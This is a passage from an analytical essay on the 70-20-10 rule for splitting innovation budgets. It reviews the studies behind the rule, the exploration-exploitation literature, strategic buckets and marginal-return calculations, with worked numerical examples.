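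The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because Day's percentages are shares of a growing total. If a company had 100 projects in 1990, about 20 of them major, it would need 177 projects in 2004 to have the same number of major ones at the lower share. A company whose list grew by more than that was attempting more major projects than before, along with many more small ones. Day objected that the small projects caused what he called internal traffic jams, which delayed every project, including the major ones. By this account, a company could keep the number and budget of its speculative projects constant and still slow them down by taking on more safe ones.

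## Do companies that follow 70-20-10 do better?

The usual evidence that companies following 70-20-10 do better comes from a 2012 article by Nagji and Tuff. It reports a study of companies in the industrial, technology and consumer goods sectors, which looked at whether any split of innovation work among core, adjacent and transformational projects was associated with a better share price. Companies that put about 70 percent of their innovation activity into core projects, 20 percent into adjacent ones and 10 percent into transformational ones outperformed their peers, and their price-earnings ratios were typically 10 to 20 percent higher.

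A price-earnings ratio is the price of one share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. If a company earns $5 a share and its shares cost $75, the ratio is 15. A premium of 10 to 20 percent would put the price between $82.50 and $90 on the same profit. Investors pay more for the same profit when they think it will grow or is unusually safe, so the ratio reflects their expectations, which may differ from what the company's research has earned.

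### An average of different splits

Nagji and Tuff describe 70-20-10 as an average across industries and countries, and offer it as a starting point for discussion rather than a formula for every company. In their sample, industrial manufacturers came closest to this split. Technology companies spent less on improving core products because their customers were eager for the next release, and makers of packaged consumer goods did little transformational work. The right split also depends on a company's competitive position. A company that has fallen behind its rivals may reasonably take more risk, as Apple did in the late 1990s, while a leader may prefer to take less. A start-up may have few core products to improve.

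They also describe three splits that made sense for the companies that used them. A diversified industrial company used 70-20-10, a mid-stage technology firm used 45-40-15, and a leading consumer goods company used 80-18-2. The last number in each is the transformational share.

These three splits average 65-26-9, which is close to 70-20-10, although only the industrial company follows that ratio. Without that company the average is still about 62-29-9, so a group can average near 70-20-10 even if none of its members divides work that way. Nagji and Tuff write in one place that companies which allocated about 70-20-10 did better, and in another that 70-20-10 is the average among companies that did better. The first statement would give a company some reason to copy the ratio, but the second gives it almost none, because the companies that did better may each have used a different split.

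### Other explanations for the premium

Nagji and Tuff do not say how many companies they studied, in which years, or whether they allowed for differences in size, debt or past growth. They also do not explain how they classified projects, which may be the most serious gap. Companies rarely publish their spending by class, so either the managers sorted their own projects or the researchers did it from outside. NASA's experience shows how much depends on who does the sorting. Both were partners at Monitor Group, a consulting firm, where they led the innovation practice and so sold advice on this subject. Their finding could still be right, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

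It is also unclear whether Nagji and Tuff started with companies' allocations or with their performance. According to a letter by the magazine's editor in the same issue, they looked at companies that had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that these shared the 70-20-10 pattern. Suppose that 40 of 200 companies beat the index, and that 28 of those 40 and 112 of the other 160 are close to 70-20-10. The proportion is 70 percent in both groups, so the ratio would have no connection with success. This is a real possibility, because Nagji and Tuff observe that most companies lean heavily towards core work.

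Even if the ratio is more common among successful companies, their success may have come before the ratio. A company with highly valued shares can raise money cheaply, and its managers are under less pressure to cancel speculative projects. *The Alchemy of Growth* recommends that a company repair its core business before it considers anything distant. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would need to record each company's split and then its share price some years later, preferably for companies that had changed their split in between.

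Failed companies are missing too. Nagji and Tuff say that Apple effectively bet its business on a few bold projects, including iTunes. A company that made an equally bold bet and lost might have gone bankrupt or been bought, and a study of current share prices would leave it out. They also cite Corporate Strategy Board research that found mature companies trying to enter new businesses fail as often as 99 percent of the time. Most such failures don't destroy the company, but leaving out the ones that do would make transformational work look safer than it is.

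A higher share price may not mean better research. After the study, analysts at funds that buy shares told Nagji and Tuff that they like the 70-20-10 split because it suggests a balance between predictable growth and longer-term bets. Nagji and Tuff offer this as an explanation of the premium. But investors could also be paying extra for a company that describes its research in reassuring proportions, whether or not the research is any good. Google had been telling analysts about the formula since 2005. A chief executive who wants a higher share price may not care about the difference, but it matters to a charity or research institute, which has no shares.

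A price-earnings ratio can also rise because profit falls. American accounting rules make companies deduct most research spending from profit in the year they spend it. If the company that earns $5 a share spends another 50 cents a share on speculative research, its profit drops to $4.50. If investors leave the price at $75, the ratio rises to 16.7, an 11 percent premium, before the research has produced anything. This would not happen if the company took the 50 cents from core projects, since total spending would stay the same. Without figures for total spending, a reader can't tell which kind of company Nagji and Tuff studied.

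Their best supporting detail is that industrial manufacturers, who came closest to 70-20-10, also had the highest price-earnings ratios relative to their peers. They say only that this "perhaps" suggests manufacturers have found the right balance for themselves. The caution is sensible, because the comparison covers only three sectors, which differ in many other ways.

### Returns of 10, 20 and 70

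In a separate study, still under way when they wrote, Nagji and Tuff looked at profit from innovation instead of share prices. They found that core work typically produced 10 percent of a company's long-run return on innovation, adjacent work 20 percent and transformational work 70 percent. These figures reverse the spending shares, and dividing each by the matching spending share gives a return per unit of spending.

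| Class | Share of spending | Share of long-run return | Return per unit of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Adjacent | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Transformational | 10% | 70% | 7 |

Transformational work thus returns 49 times as much per dollar as core work. A value of 1 in the last column represents the company's average return, which may be a profit or a loss. If a company spends $100 million on innovation and earns $300 million from it in the long run, these shares imply that core work costs $70 million and brings in $30 million, while transformational work costs $10 million and brings in $210 million. For core work to break even, the portfolio would have to earn $700 million, seven times its cost.

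Few companies can be doing that well, so either most of them lose money on most of their innovation or the figures are incomplete. Core work often protects income that a company already has. A small improvement that stops customers from leaving is valuable, but it could easily count as no gain because it doesn't raise profit above last year's. Also, when an experiment succeeds, later improvements to it are core work, as they would be for Google Earth if Google now regards maps as part of its main business. If the researchers credited all the later income to the original experiment, the 70 percent would include the results of years of core work. Nagji and Tuff do not explain how they handled either problem.

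The 10-20-70 figures also describe only high performers that invest in all three classes. Suppose 20 companies each spend $10 million on transformational work. Two earn $70 million each, and the other 18 earn nothing. The two winners made $7 for each dollar spent, but the group spent $200 million to earn $140 million, or 70 cents for each dollar. A researcher who studied only the winners would find the return of 7 in the table and conclude that long shots are very profitable, even though they lost money on average.

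Even if every company earned a return of 7, a director still wouldn't know where to put the next million dollars. The company with the $100 million budget might have spent $4 million of its transformational money on the one idea that earned the whole $210 million, and $6 million on ideas that earned nothing, for an average return of 21 to 1. Another $10 million would earn nothing if the company has no more ideas of that quality, but could earn another $210 million if it has one. The 10-20-70 split of returns would be the same in both cases. Only marginal returns could show that money ought to move, and Nagji and Tuff report only averages.

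The averages don't support 70-20-10 either. If an extra dollar of transformational work earned 49 times as much as a dollar of core work, the most successful companies would be wasting most of their money and ought to stop core work altogether. Nagji and Tuff instead write that companies must keep most of their effort in the core because of the risk in the other two classes. Like Brin's diminishing returns, that risk doesn't explain why the core share should be 70 percent.

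Later writers have dropped the qualifications. A Deloitte guide for public-sector managers presents 10-20-70 as the "expected returns" of the three classes and doesn't mention that the figures come from high performers. A government agency that planned on this basis would be using the high performers' record as its own forecast. The public and charitable bodies in the guide also use a variety of splits. The global health bureau of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, put 70 to 90 percent of its innovation effort into improving known solutions and 10 to 30 percent into inventing new ones. The Gates Foundation planned to spend a quarter of a $1.7 billion education programme on big bets. As evidence that USAID's approach worked, Deloitte cites a presence in 33 countries and a target of two to three million lives saved, but a target can't show that the split was a good one.

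### Exploration and company value

Academic researchers have studied a similar question in terms of exploration and exploitation, which the organisational theorist James March distinguished in 1991. Exploration means trying uncertain options in order to learn, and exploitation means using the option that looks best now. A company that only exploits becomes very good at something that is going out of date, while one that only explores keeps paying for experiments and never uses what it learns. If March was right, performance should rise with the share of exploration up to some point and then fall, forming an upside-down U.

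Many researchers who followed March measured exploration and exploitation as separate quantities, so a company could score highly on both. This method suits a company with a growing budget, but an allocation ratio divides a fixed budget. Studies that measure exploration as a share of the total are more useful for assessing 70-20-10.

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, measured exploration from the wording of news reports. Their sample was 279 manufacturing and information technology companies from the 1989 S&P 500, followed until 2004. A computer program searched 258,513 Reuters reports with the companies' names in the headlines for words from March's definitions. "Search", "risk", "experiment" and "innovate" counted as exploration, and "production", "efficiency" and "implement" as exploitation. Each company's exploration share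 for the year was the number of exploration words divided by the total of both kinds.

They compared this share with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. They found the upside-down U, which peaks at about 73 percent of words in their equation, and about 80 percent of the companies were below that peak. But for a company in an industry of average research intensity, going from 50 to 73 percent adds only about 0.01 to Q in the same year. The gain would build up to roughly 0.07 if the company stayed at 73 percent for many years.

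The 73 percent comes from counting words in news reports, so it is not a share of a budget. One sample sentence, about a company that had halted a trial of artificial blood, contains an exploration word because the reporter mentioned a long "search". Another is about two chip makers' plan to reduce their customers' "risks". The researchers removed obvious errors such as "Internet Explorer" and "PlayStation". They also had people classify the news about 14 companies by hand, and the results agreed only moderately with the word counts (a correlation of 0.52). Journalists may also write more about innovation when a company's shares are doing well.

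Uotila and colleagues tried to deal with that last problem by using each company's earlier figures to separate the effect of exploration on value from the effect of value on exploration. This improves on a simple correlation but doesn't fully solve the problem. The usual check on such a model gave a perfect 1.00, which tends to happen when a model contains so many earlier figures that it can hardly fail the check, though the researchers report similar results with fewer figures. The downward half of the curve is also less certain than the upward half, because it met only a looser standard of statistical significance.

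Patents provide a measure closer to research itself. In *Technological activities and their impact on the financial performance of the firm*, Belderbos, Faems and colleagues studied 168 research-intensive companies from Europe, the United States and Japan between 1996 and 2003. The companies worked in chemicals, pharmaceuticals, computing and communications hardware, electronics, or machinery. The researchers classified 170,510 patent applications using a system of 628 technical fields. A field counted as new if the company had not patented in it during the previous five years, and it kept that status for three years. Patents in new fields counted as exploration.

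Tobin's Q again rose and then fell as the exploration share grew. It peaked at a share of 39 percent, and 87 percent of the yearly observations were below that level. Two other versions of the equation put the peak at about 42 and 45 percent. The average company's share was 19 percent. By the researchers' estimates, a company that moved from 19 to 39 percent would have a Q about 2 percent higher in the same year, and eventually about 10 percent higher if it kept to the new share. However, adding exploration to the equation only raised the proportion of variation in company value it explained from 80.8 to 80.9 percent, because the previous year's value already predicted most of that variation.

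A field can be new to a company without being speculative. A car maker's first patent for ordinary packaging counts as exploring, while a chemist's speculative idea in the company's oldest field counts as exploiting. Google similarly counted Brin's new mathematics for search as core work. The 39 percent therefore probably includes much of what Nagji and Tuff would call adjacent work, so it is fairer to compare it with the 30 percent that 70-20-10 gives to adjacent and transformational work together. The two figures are not far apart, but the first is a share of patents and the second a share of activity.

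The typical company's exploration share was 19 percent, but only 7 percent of all the patents in the sample were exploratory, because the biggest patenting companies mostly stayed in familiar fields. Small companies have worked in fewer fields, so their next patent is more likely to be in a new one. Belderbos and colleagues controlled for research spending relative to assets, industry and country, but not for company size itself, so some of the apparent effect of exploration could come from being small. They also compared exploration with value in the same year, so their comparison can't show whether exploration raised a company's value or a high value helped the company fund exploration.

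They found that companies that owned more of their exploratory patents jointly with outsiders had lower market values, perhaps because they would have to share the proceeds. These companies also tended to explore more the following year. A fixed ratio doesn't distinguish between joint and solo projects.

### How many projects, and when to stop them

How much a company spends on research seems to be a poor guide to its results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Innovation Efforts Will Pay?* reports a study by the consulting firm Booz & Co. of public companies that accounted for almost 60 percent of the world's research and development spending. The study generally found that, above a certain minimum, a company's spending did not correlate with its growth in sales or profit. How a company spends the money may matter more.

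*Resource Allocation Flexibility for Innovation Performance*, by Klingebiel and Rammer, supports this with a survey of 1,495 German companies that had worked on new products between 2006 and 2008. The companies reported how many innovation projects they had pursued and whether they had stopped any early, and the researchers adjusted the number of projects for company size. Companies with more projects sold more new products, and the effect was largest for products that were new to the whole market. Spending per project made little difference.

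Having many projects helped more in industries where sales were hard to predict, and among the 40 percent of companies that had stopped at least one project. Larger companies with long lists are more likely to have stopped something, but Klingebiel and Rammer got the same result when they counted only companies that had cut a sizeable part of their list. They also checked a smaller group and found no sign that earlier success had led companies to take on more projects. The published version, *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2014), found that starting many projects and dropping the weak ones helped most at companies aiming for more novel products.

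They measured success by sales, so a company that spent $20 million on extra projects to sell $10 million of new products would appear to have gained. They also counted projects of every kind and didn't estimate the best share for speculative ones. But if their result holds for speculative projects, it matters how many ideas a company starts and whether it drops the weak ones, which a ratio doesn't specify. In the group of 100, the director could put all ten explorers on one idea for a year, or start them on five ideas and drop the three weakest after four months. Both plans give 10 percent to speculative work. Klingebiel and Rammer's results suggest the second is better, at least where nobody can tell in advance which idea will succeed.

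### A ratio for every industry?

| Study | Companies | What the share measures | Measure of success | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagji and Tuff | three sectors, number not given | innovation activity | price-earnings ratio | 10% transformational on average; 2% to 15% in their examples |
| Uotila and colleagues | 279 from the S&P 500, 1989–2004 | words in news reports | Tobin's Q | about 73% exploration |
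| Belderbos and colleagues | 168 in five industries, 1996–2003 | patents in fields new to the company | Tobin's Q | 39% exploration |
| Klingebiel and Rammer | 1,495 in Germany, 2006–2008 | number of projects, not a share | sales of new products | none estimated |

None of these researchers found one ratio that suits companies in every industry. Nagji and Tuff say that the right balance varies. Uotila and colleagues found that exploration made little difference in industries that do little research, but much more in those that do a lot. Their equation gives a best share of words of about 73 percent in industries of both average and high research intensity, but missing it matters much more in the high-intensity ones. Belderbos and colleagues fitted a single curve to five industries, all of them research-intensive, so they could not have found separate best shares for drugs and machinery even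 if these exist.

The best share may also change over time, which a single figure for 1996 to 2003 would not show. Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018), in *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, studied how companies' allocations change and how the companies perform in the long term.

In both curves, most large companies explored less than the most highly valued ones did. The curves also suggest that the exact share matters little near the peak. In the patent study, company value is within 1 percent of its peak in the same year at any exploration share between about 26 and 53 percent, and within 5 percent even after many years. At a share of 10 percent, the value is about 5 percent below the peak in the same year, and the gap widens if the company stays there. A company in one of those industries would have had good reason to worry about exploring far too little, but hardly any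 reason to debate whether to explore 30 or 40 percent.

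## Why reserve a share at all, instead of funding the best projects first?

An organisation that could value every project correctly would not need a reserved share. It would rank its projects by value and fund them in order until the money ran out. A rule that sets aside 10 percent for speculative work cannot improve on this, because the organisation could already choose any set of projects the rule allows. The rule changes nothing if enough speculative projects already rank near the top, and otherwise it replaces better projects with worse ones. This holds even with diminishing returns, because the ranking would already place the thousandth engineer on web search below the tenth.

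Suppose a research director can afford five projects of equal cost. She has six core candidates, each worth 3, and four speculative ones, each worth 4. Her review committee scores the core projects correctly but gives the speculative ones only 2 each. If she funds projects in order of score, she picks five core projects, worth 15. If she reserves one place for speculative work, she funds four core projects and one speculative one, worth 16. If the committee had scored every project correctly, she would have funded all four speculative projects and one core project, worth 19.

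The reserve therefore recovers only 1 of the 4 points the director lost to bad scoring. Correcting the scores of just two speculative projects would do better, giving a total of 17. If the committee was right that the speculative projects are worth 2, the reserved place lowers the total to 14. If the director knows only that they are worth either 4 or 2, the reserve raises the expected total in a single year only if she thinks the committee is more likely wrong than right.

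An alternative to reserving a share is to score projects more accurately. *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023) recommends this, arguing that project reviews tend to look backward and that companies don't update their business cases with better data. It proposes estimating each project's value several times as information arrives, and scoring it on several dimensions. This should work well for projects that produce data, but a speculative agenda has no early test of progress, so later estimates may rest on the same guesses as the first.

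### What has to go wrong

Reviewers may underrate projects that rarely succeed. Suppose a speculative project has a 1 in 50 chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 4. A reviewer who has watched 20 such projects has a 67 percent chance of never having seen one succeed, and could sensibly conclude that they are worthless. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) argues that scientists come to underrate their chances of a major discovery because their experience rarely includes one. Reviewers can also overrate such projects. A reviewer who has seen one success in 20 would estimate the expected value at 10, which may be why a company with one famous breakthrough is too keen on the next speculative project.

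Managers may also have reasons to avoid projects they know are good. If a project has a 2 percent chance of success, its manager will almost certainly have a failure to explain. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, the management professor Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat gives the example of Microsoft, which once ranked its employees against each other and dismissed the bottom 10 percent. He thinks such policies discourage middle managers from pushing the boundaries. He may be right, though Microsoft changed in many other ways over the same years. A reserve alone wouldn't solve this problem, because nervous managers could fill it with the safest projects that qualified.

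Urgent work can displace slow work even when the scores are correct and the managers are brave, because the director ranks projects once a year but people ask to borrow staff every week. The damage can also compound. Suppose each week of preparation a team skips adds two weeks of repairs the following year. A team that skips five weeks this year then needs ten weeks for repairs next year. If it takes those from preparation, it needs twenty the year after. Neither an annual ranking nor a reserve that the director checks only once a year can stop this.

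Finally, some skills take years to build, so an organisation can't wait until it needs them to start. Levinthal and March observe that it is hard to know in advance which skills to build. They cite Ford, which became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to close its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. They also note that an organisation with some competence in a new field can better judge whether to invest more in it, so a small programme can make the scores more accurate as well as preserve the skills.

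This last effect can change the director's calculation a great deal. Suppose one year of work on one speculative project would show her whether the whole class is worth 4 or 2, and that she will face the same kind of choice next year. The reserve gains or loses 1 point this year, as before. Next year, if the projects turn out to be worth 4, she can fund all of them and get 19 instead of 15. Over the two years, the reserve is now worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that the committee has undervalued speculative work. A committee that counted the value of learning would have given the first project a higher score, so the reserve is still making up for incomplete scoring. The calculation also assumes that a year is enough to learn something, so it is weakest for agendas that could run for ten years without a sign of success or failure, which are the ones people most often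 want to protect.

### March and the drift towards exploitation

The case for reserving a share for speculative work depends on organisations underrating it more often than they overrate it. The best-known argument that they do comes from March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He held that the returns from exploration are less certain than those from exploitation, arrive later, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that explored. An improvement to a search engine shows up in next month's figures, while an experiment may produce results years later in another department. An organisation that adjusts its spending in response to results will therefore learn about its existing work first and move resources there.

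Practice strengthens the effect. Suppose a team's usual method yields 3 a year, and each year of practice adds 0.2. A new method would yield only 2 at first, but each year of practice would add 0.5. After ten years of practice, the new method would yield 7 a year and the old one 5. A team that chooses the method with the higher current yield each year never learns this, because it practises only the old one. The old method's apparent lead also grows, from 3 against 2 in the first year to 3.2 against 2 in the second. The team's estimates of each year's returns are correct, but ranking by them keeps it on the worse method permanently.

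March also modelled how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 facts, and the organisation has an official view on each fact. People gradually adopt the official views, which in turn move towards the beliefs of people who are right about more of the facts than the official views are. Eventually everyone agrees, but sometimes on false beliefs. Across 80 simulations of each setting, the official views ended up most accurate when they responded quickly to people's beliefs and people were slow to adopt the official views. Slow learners kept their unusual beliefs long enough for the organisation to pick up the correct ones.

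In a simulation where each fact had a 2 percent chance of changing in every period, an organisation with fixed staff eventually did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the staff each period kept the organisation's knowledge at a moderate level, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced.

March's remedies were slower socialisation and moderate turnover. He did not propose a fixed share, and he warned that working out the best balance would be difficult. His paper therefore supports the worry behind 70-20-10 more than the rule itself. It also suggests that explorers who already hold all the group's beliefs would add little, whatever share of the budget they received.

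His other model concerns competition. When an organisation has one rival, a higher average performance always helps it win, and greater variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more and the average matters less. Suppose coming first in a large field takes a score of 2.5, and an ordinary organisation's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It reaches 2.5 about 0.6 percent of the time. Raising its average to 0.5 increases the chance to 2.3 percent, and so does lowering its average to −0.5 while raising the standard deviation to 1.5. An organisation that gains only by being the best can therefore benefit from exploring, even if this somewhat lowers its average results. March points out that variability does harm when the aim is to avoid coming last.

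Levinthal and March added that even a well-run organisation might explore less than would be good for its field, because successful discoveries spread to others while the explorer bears the losses from failures. Each organisation may do best by copying, but if they all copy, there will be no new discoveries to copy. A reserve can therefore leave the organisation that adopts it worse off while benefiting everyone else. A funder that supports several organisations would gain from all their discoveries, so it has a stronger reason to require reserves than any one organisation has to adopt one.

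### Strategic buckets and time

Management researchers call money that an organisation reserves for one class of project a strategic bucket, and projects in a bucket compete only with each other. In *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio*, Chao and Kavadias (2008) modelled the choice between a bucket for incremental work and one for radical work. They found that the choice depends on how long the company is willing to commit.

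In their model, an incremental programme has a good chance of success in each period, a low cost and a modest prize. A radical programme has a smaller chance, a higher cost and a larger prize. In any single period the incremental programme has the higher expected value. Each programme runs until it succeeds or until the company stops it after *m* periods. If the prize is *V*, the cost per period *c* and the chance of success per period *p*, and money next year is worth as much as money now, the expected profit is

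(*V* − *c*/*p*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*).

The second bracket is the chance of success within *m* periods. Suppose the incremental programme has a prize of 10, costs 1 a year and has a 50 percent chance of success each year. The radical programme has a prize of 40, costs 2 a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year.

| Years committed | Expected profit, incremental | Expected profit, radical |
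|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

A company that compares the programmes one year at a time will see 4 against 2 every year and never choose the radical one. A reserve that lasts ten years would earn it 13 instead of 8, but one that lasts only three years would earn 5.4 instead of 7. In this model, a company therefore needs to fix how long the reserve will last as well as its share of the budget, and would do better not to create one if it expects to move the money elsewhere within a few years.

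The better choice also depends on how stable the market and the technology are. Suppose a change in either could end the company's chosen programme after two years and force it to start again, and that the company is otherwise committed for ten years. With the numbers above, the incremental programme becomes the better choice once the chance of such a change exceeds about 70 percent. Chao and Kavadias conclude that instability favours incremental work. They find that radical work is favoured by complexity, meaning the number of unknown interactions among the features that determine a product's performance. A likely reason is that when features interact, a team that changes one at a time can reach a design that no single change will improve, although a very different design would be better. Chao and Kavadias tested these effects on simulated products with 15 features, varying how many features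 interacted, how many a programme could change at once, and how often the environment changed.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the incremental programme ends when it succeeds and the company doesn't start another. If the company could begin an equally good small project after every success, incremental work would earn 4 a year indefinitely against 2 for radical work, and the company should never switch. The case for the radical bucket is thus strongest where small improvements run out. Chao and Kavadias also studied a version in which only the best result found so far counts, and radical work is again the better choice over a long enough period.

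In another version, the company chooses again in each period. The best plan is to start with radical work, if there is enough time, and switch once to incremental work near the end. With the numbers above and ten years to go, the company would do eight years of radical work and then two of incremental work. A company with a single goal and a deadline would therefore do better to change its split over time than to keep a constant ratio.

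### Strategic buckets and what managers know

Chao and Kavadias assume that the company knows each programme's odds, but the people who run a project usually know more about it than the executives who fund it. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias (2015), in *Strategic Resource Allocation*, compared ways of deciding in that situation. In a top-down process, senior managers set the resources for each project, so they keep control but have less precise information. In a bottom-up process, project managers decide. They know more but may want different things from senior managers. With strategic buckets, senior managers set a sum for each category of work, and project managers decide which category each project belongs in.

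They found no process that was always best. Bottom-up decisions worked better for more challenging projects. Penalties for failure narrowed the range of work companies attempted and could stop profitable projects from being approved. But the same penalties made buckets workable, and at their best, buckets could then match the allocation a fully informed company would choose.

An example shows why a penalty might have both effects. Suppose a manager earns a $100,000 bonus if a project succeeds. A routine project has a 50 percent chance of success with $1 million and a 55 percent chance with $5 million. Without a penalty, the manager will file it in the $5 million category, because the extra money costs the manager nothing. Now suppose the company deducts $4,000 for every $1 million spent on a failed project. The manager expects $48,000 from the small category and $46,000 from the large one,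 and so files the project correctly. But a manager who proposes a $5 million project with a 10 percent chance of success expects to lose $8,000, so nobody will propose one. With a 20 percent chance, the manager still expects to gain $4,000. A penalty that leads managers to file projects correctly can therefore also remove the projects least likely to succeed from the speculative bucket.

Hutchison-Krupat told Darden that buckets protect money and also get project managers to reveal what they know. His example is a chemical company he calls Alpha, which could make only a small amount of a new material for two years. Health care customers would value the material's performance, but regulation meant they would buy little during those two years. Other customers would buy sooner but teach the company less about what its key customers wanted. He argues that if Alpha had used a single ranking with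 weights for short-term and long-term goals, either the short-term goal would have crowded out the long-term one, or people would have misrepresented a project's long-term value to get it approved. Alpha instead set up one bucket for short-term revenue and another for long-term sales potential, and ranked its options within each. He reports no sales figures, so the example shows how the method works but not whether it was profitable.

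He also says that every large organisation pursuing innovation should use some form of buckets, and that the best kind has a high tolerance for failure. This is in tension with his view that failure must have some consequences. The consequences could perhaps depend on whether people described the project honestly instead of on its outcome, but that works only if someone can later tell an honestly described risky project from a poorly chosen one.

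*Organizational Enablers for NPD Portfolio Selection*, a later paper by Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias, looks at the stage before projects are chosen. Most models take the list of candidate projects as given, but an organisation's own staff draw up that list. In the paper's model, two managers from different departments must agree on a project before it goes ahead, and each knows things about their own department that the senior manager does not. They found that this hidden information reduces the set of projects the company considers profitable. A reserve can't help with a project that nobody has proposed, so a director whose reserved places attract only weak candidates may need to change the incentives before changing the share.

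Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias also describe the economist Gustavo Manso's 2011 argument that companies should pay some reward for exploratory efforts that fail, because cautious employees will otherwise choose the safer task. They contrast two drug companies that reorganised their research in the early 2000s. Wyeth centralised decisions and made incentives harsher, and its new drug applications declined. GSK gave its scientists more power and went from 2 products in late-stage development to 34 in eight years. They caution that neither outcome can be traced directly to the reorganisation.

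### The forms a rule can take

The director with five places could write her rule in several ways. A floor sets a minimum share for speculative work, a ceiling sets a maximum, a range sets both, and an exact split fixes the share. The table gives the total value of her five projects under each rule. The core projects are still worth 3, but the speculative ones may be worth 4 or 2, and the committee may score them at either value.

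| Rule for speculative places | Worth 4, scored 4 | Worth 4, scored 2 | Worth 2, scored 2 | Worth 2, scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fund by score | 19 | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Floor of one | 19 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Ceiling of one | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Range of one to two | 17 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Exactly one | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Every row averages 15. If all four cases are equally likely, meaning the scores carry no information, the rules differ only in how far the result can be from the average. A rule is worth adopting only if the scores tend to be wrong in a particular direction.

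A floor guards against the drift that March described. It beats funding by score if the committee's low scores for speculative work are wrong more than half the time. The drawback is that the director must fund a poor speculative project in years when there are no good ones. Unlike an exact split, a floor lets her fund all four when the committee recognises their value.

A ceiling guards against what Levinthal and March call the failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have experience with them. An organisation that abandons each idea after its first disappointing year and tries another may never stay with one long enough to benefit. A ceiling limits how much of the organisation can get caught in this cycle, but it also means turning away good ideas when there are many of them. It doesn't make anyone persist with an idea. That requires a commitment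 of time, like the one in Chao and Kavadias's model.

A range gives the director part of the protection of both a floor and a ceiling. If the committee's scores are accurate, they still have some influence, but she gives up 2 points when the committee correctly scores the speculative projects at 4. People can also argue every year about where in the range the speculative share should fall, and those with urgent deadlines may keep winning until it settles at the minimum.

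An exact split prevents anyone from enlarging a class's share by inflating the scores of its projects. It is also simple to announce and check, provided the classes are clearly defined. But it prevents accurate scores from changing the shares too, and people may keep following it after the reason for it has gone. Innosight, a consulting firm, describes something similar at Intel. When memory chips had fallen to 4 percent of the company's sales, they still took a third of its research spending, although lower-level managers had already left the memory business. A split that fixes 70 percent for the core could keep money going to a declining business in the same way.

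Protected staff time reserves people instead of projects or money. It is the most direct way to keep staff from being borrowed for other work each week and losing their skills, since the same people stay on the same problem. But the organisation can't reassign them in an emergency, when they might be far more useful elsewhere. Protected time also fails if managers still judge people by their other work, as Google's engineers found when their 20 percent time became overtime. It does little for research whose main cost is equipment or computing.

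A separate unit with its own budget gives speculative work the most protection, because core managers neither review its projects nor control its staff. This shields it from both their deadlines and the incentives that make them cautious. Levinthal and March doubted that such a unit would explore much. They thought the most likely outcome was varied but uncoordinated exploitation, with each unit refining its own speciality and only the organisation as a whole looking adventurous. Separation also makes it harder for the people who set the budget to know what the unit is doing. Cambridge Judge Business School reports research suggesting that headquarters overseeing many dissimilar businesses may lack detailed knowledge of each and become slower to move money between them. In a group of 100 people, a unit of ten would also need its own leader and perhaps its own administrator, which could leave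 eight people to do the research.

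## How can the right share be calculated?

The usual way to find a share is to compare what the last unit of effort achieves in each class of work, and to divide effort so that these amounts are equal. Suppose the last researcher a director assigned to safety testing adds 3 units of value a year, and the last one assigned to a mathematical agenda adds 5. Moving one person from testing to mathematics gains about 2 units a year. As she moves more people, testing loses more with each departure and mathematics gains less from each arrival, until another move would gain nothing. An agenda should get nobody if its first researcher would add less than the last researcher adds on each staffed agenda.

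A director who has not yet allocated any of the budget can reach the same division by spending on the option with the best marginal return until another option beats it, then switching to that one. This rule of thumb comes from the forum essay *concave and convex altruism*. It requires marginal returns, so average figures such as Nagji and Tuff's 10-20-70 aren't enough to apply it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a large funder of AI safety research, has long tried to equalise marginal returns within its cause areas and sometimes across them. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains why it now wants to look beyond this rule. Many of its best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up, and these grants turned out far better than the weakest grant it was willing to make. The rule divides effort among known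 options and does not account for the value of creating new ones, so a director who compares only the projects on her list would miss such cases.

### Logarithmic returns

To turn the rule into percentages, the director needs to know how quickly returns diminish. The simplest assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of effort on an agenda adds the same value. Going from 5 researchers to 10 is then worth as much as going from 50 to 100.

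Let *x* be the effort an agenda receives and *w* its weight, meaning its chance of success times the value of success, with the chance judged at the same level of effort for every agenda. The director has a budget *B* and wants to maximise the sum of *w* log *x* over all her agendas. One more unit on an agenda then yields *w*/*x*. If that figure is to be the same everywhere, *x* must be proportional to *w*, and since the shares must add up to the budget,

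*x* = *B* × *w* / (sum of all the weights).

Each agenda therefore gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight, so 70-20-10 is right when the weights are in the ratio 7:2:1. For example, core work might have a 70 percent chance of a result worth 10, adjacent work a 40 percent chance of a result worth 5, and speculative work a 1 percent chance of a result worth 100. Multiplying each chance by the value of the result gives weights of 7, 2 and 1.

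If speculative research has a 3 percent chance of success instead of 1 percent, its weight triples, the weights add up to 12, and the best split becomes about 58-17-25. Few people could say with confidence whether an untried idea has a 1 percent or a 3 percent chance of working, so a director who accepts this calculation may still not know whether to give speculative research 10 percent or 25 percent.

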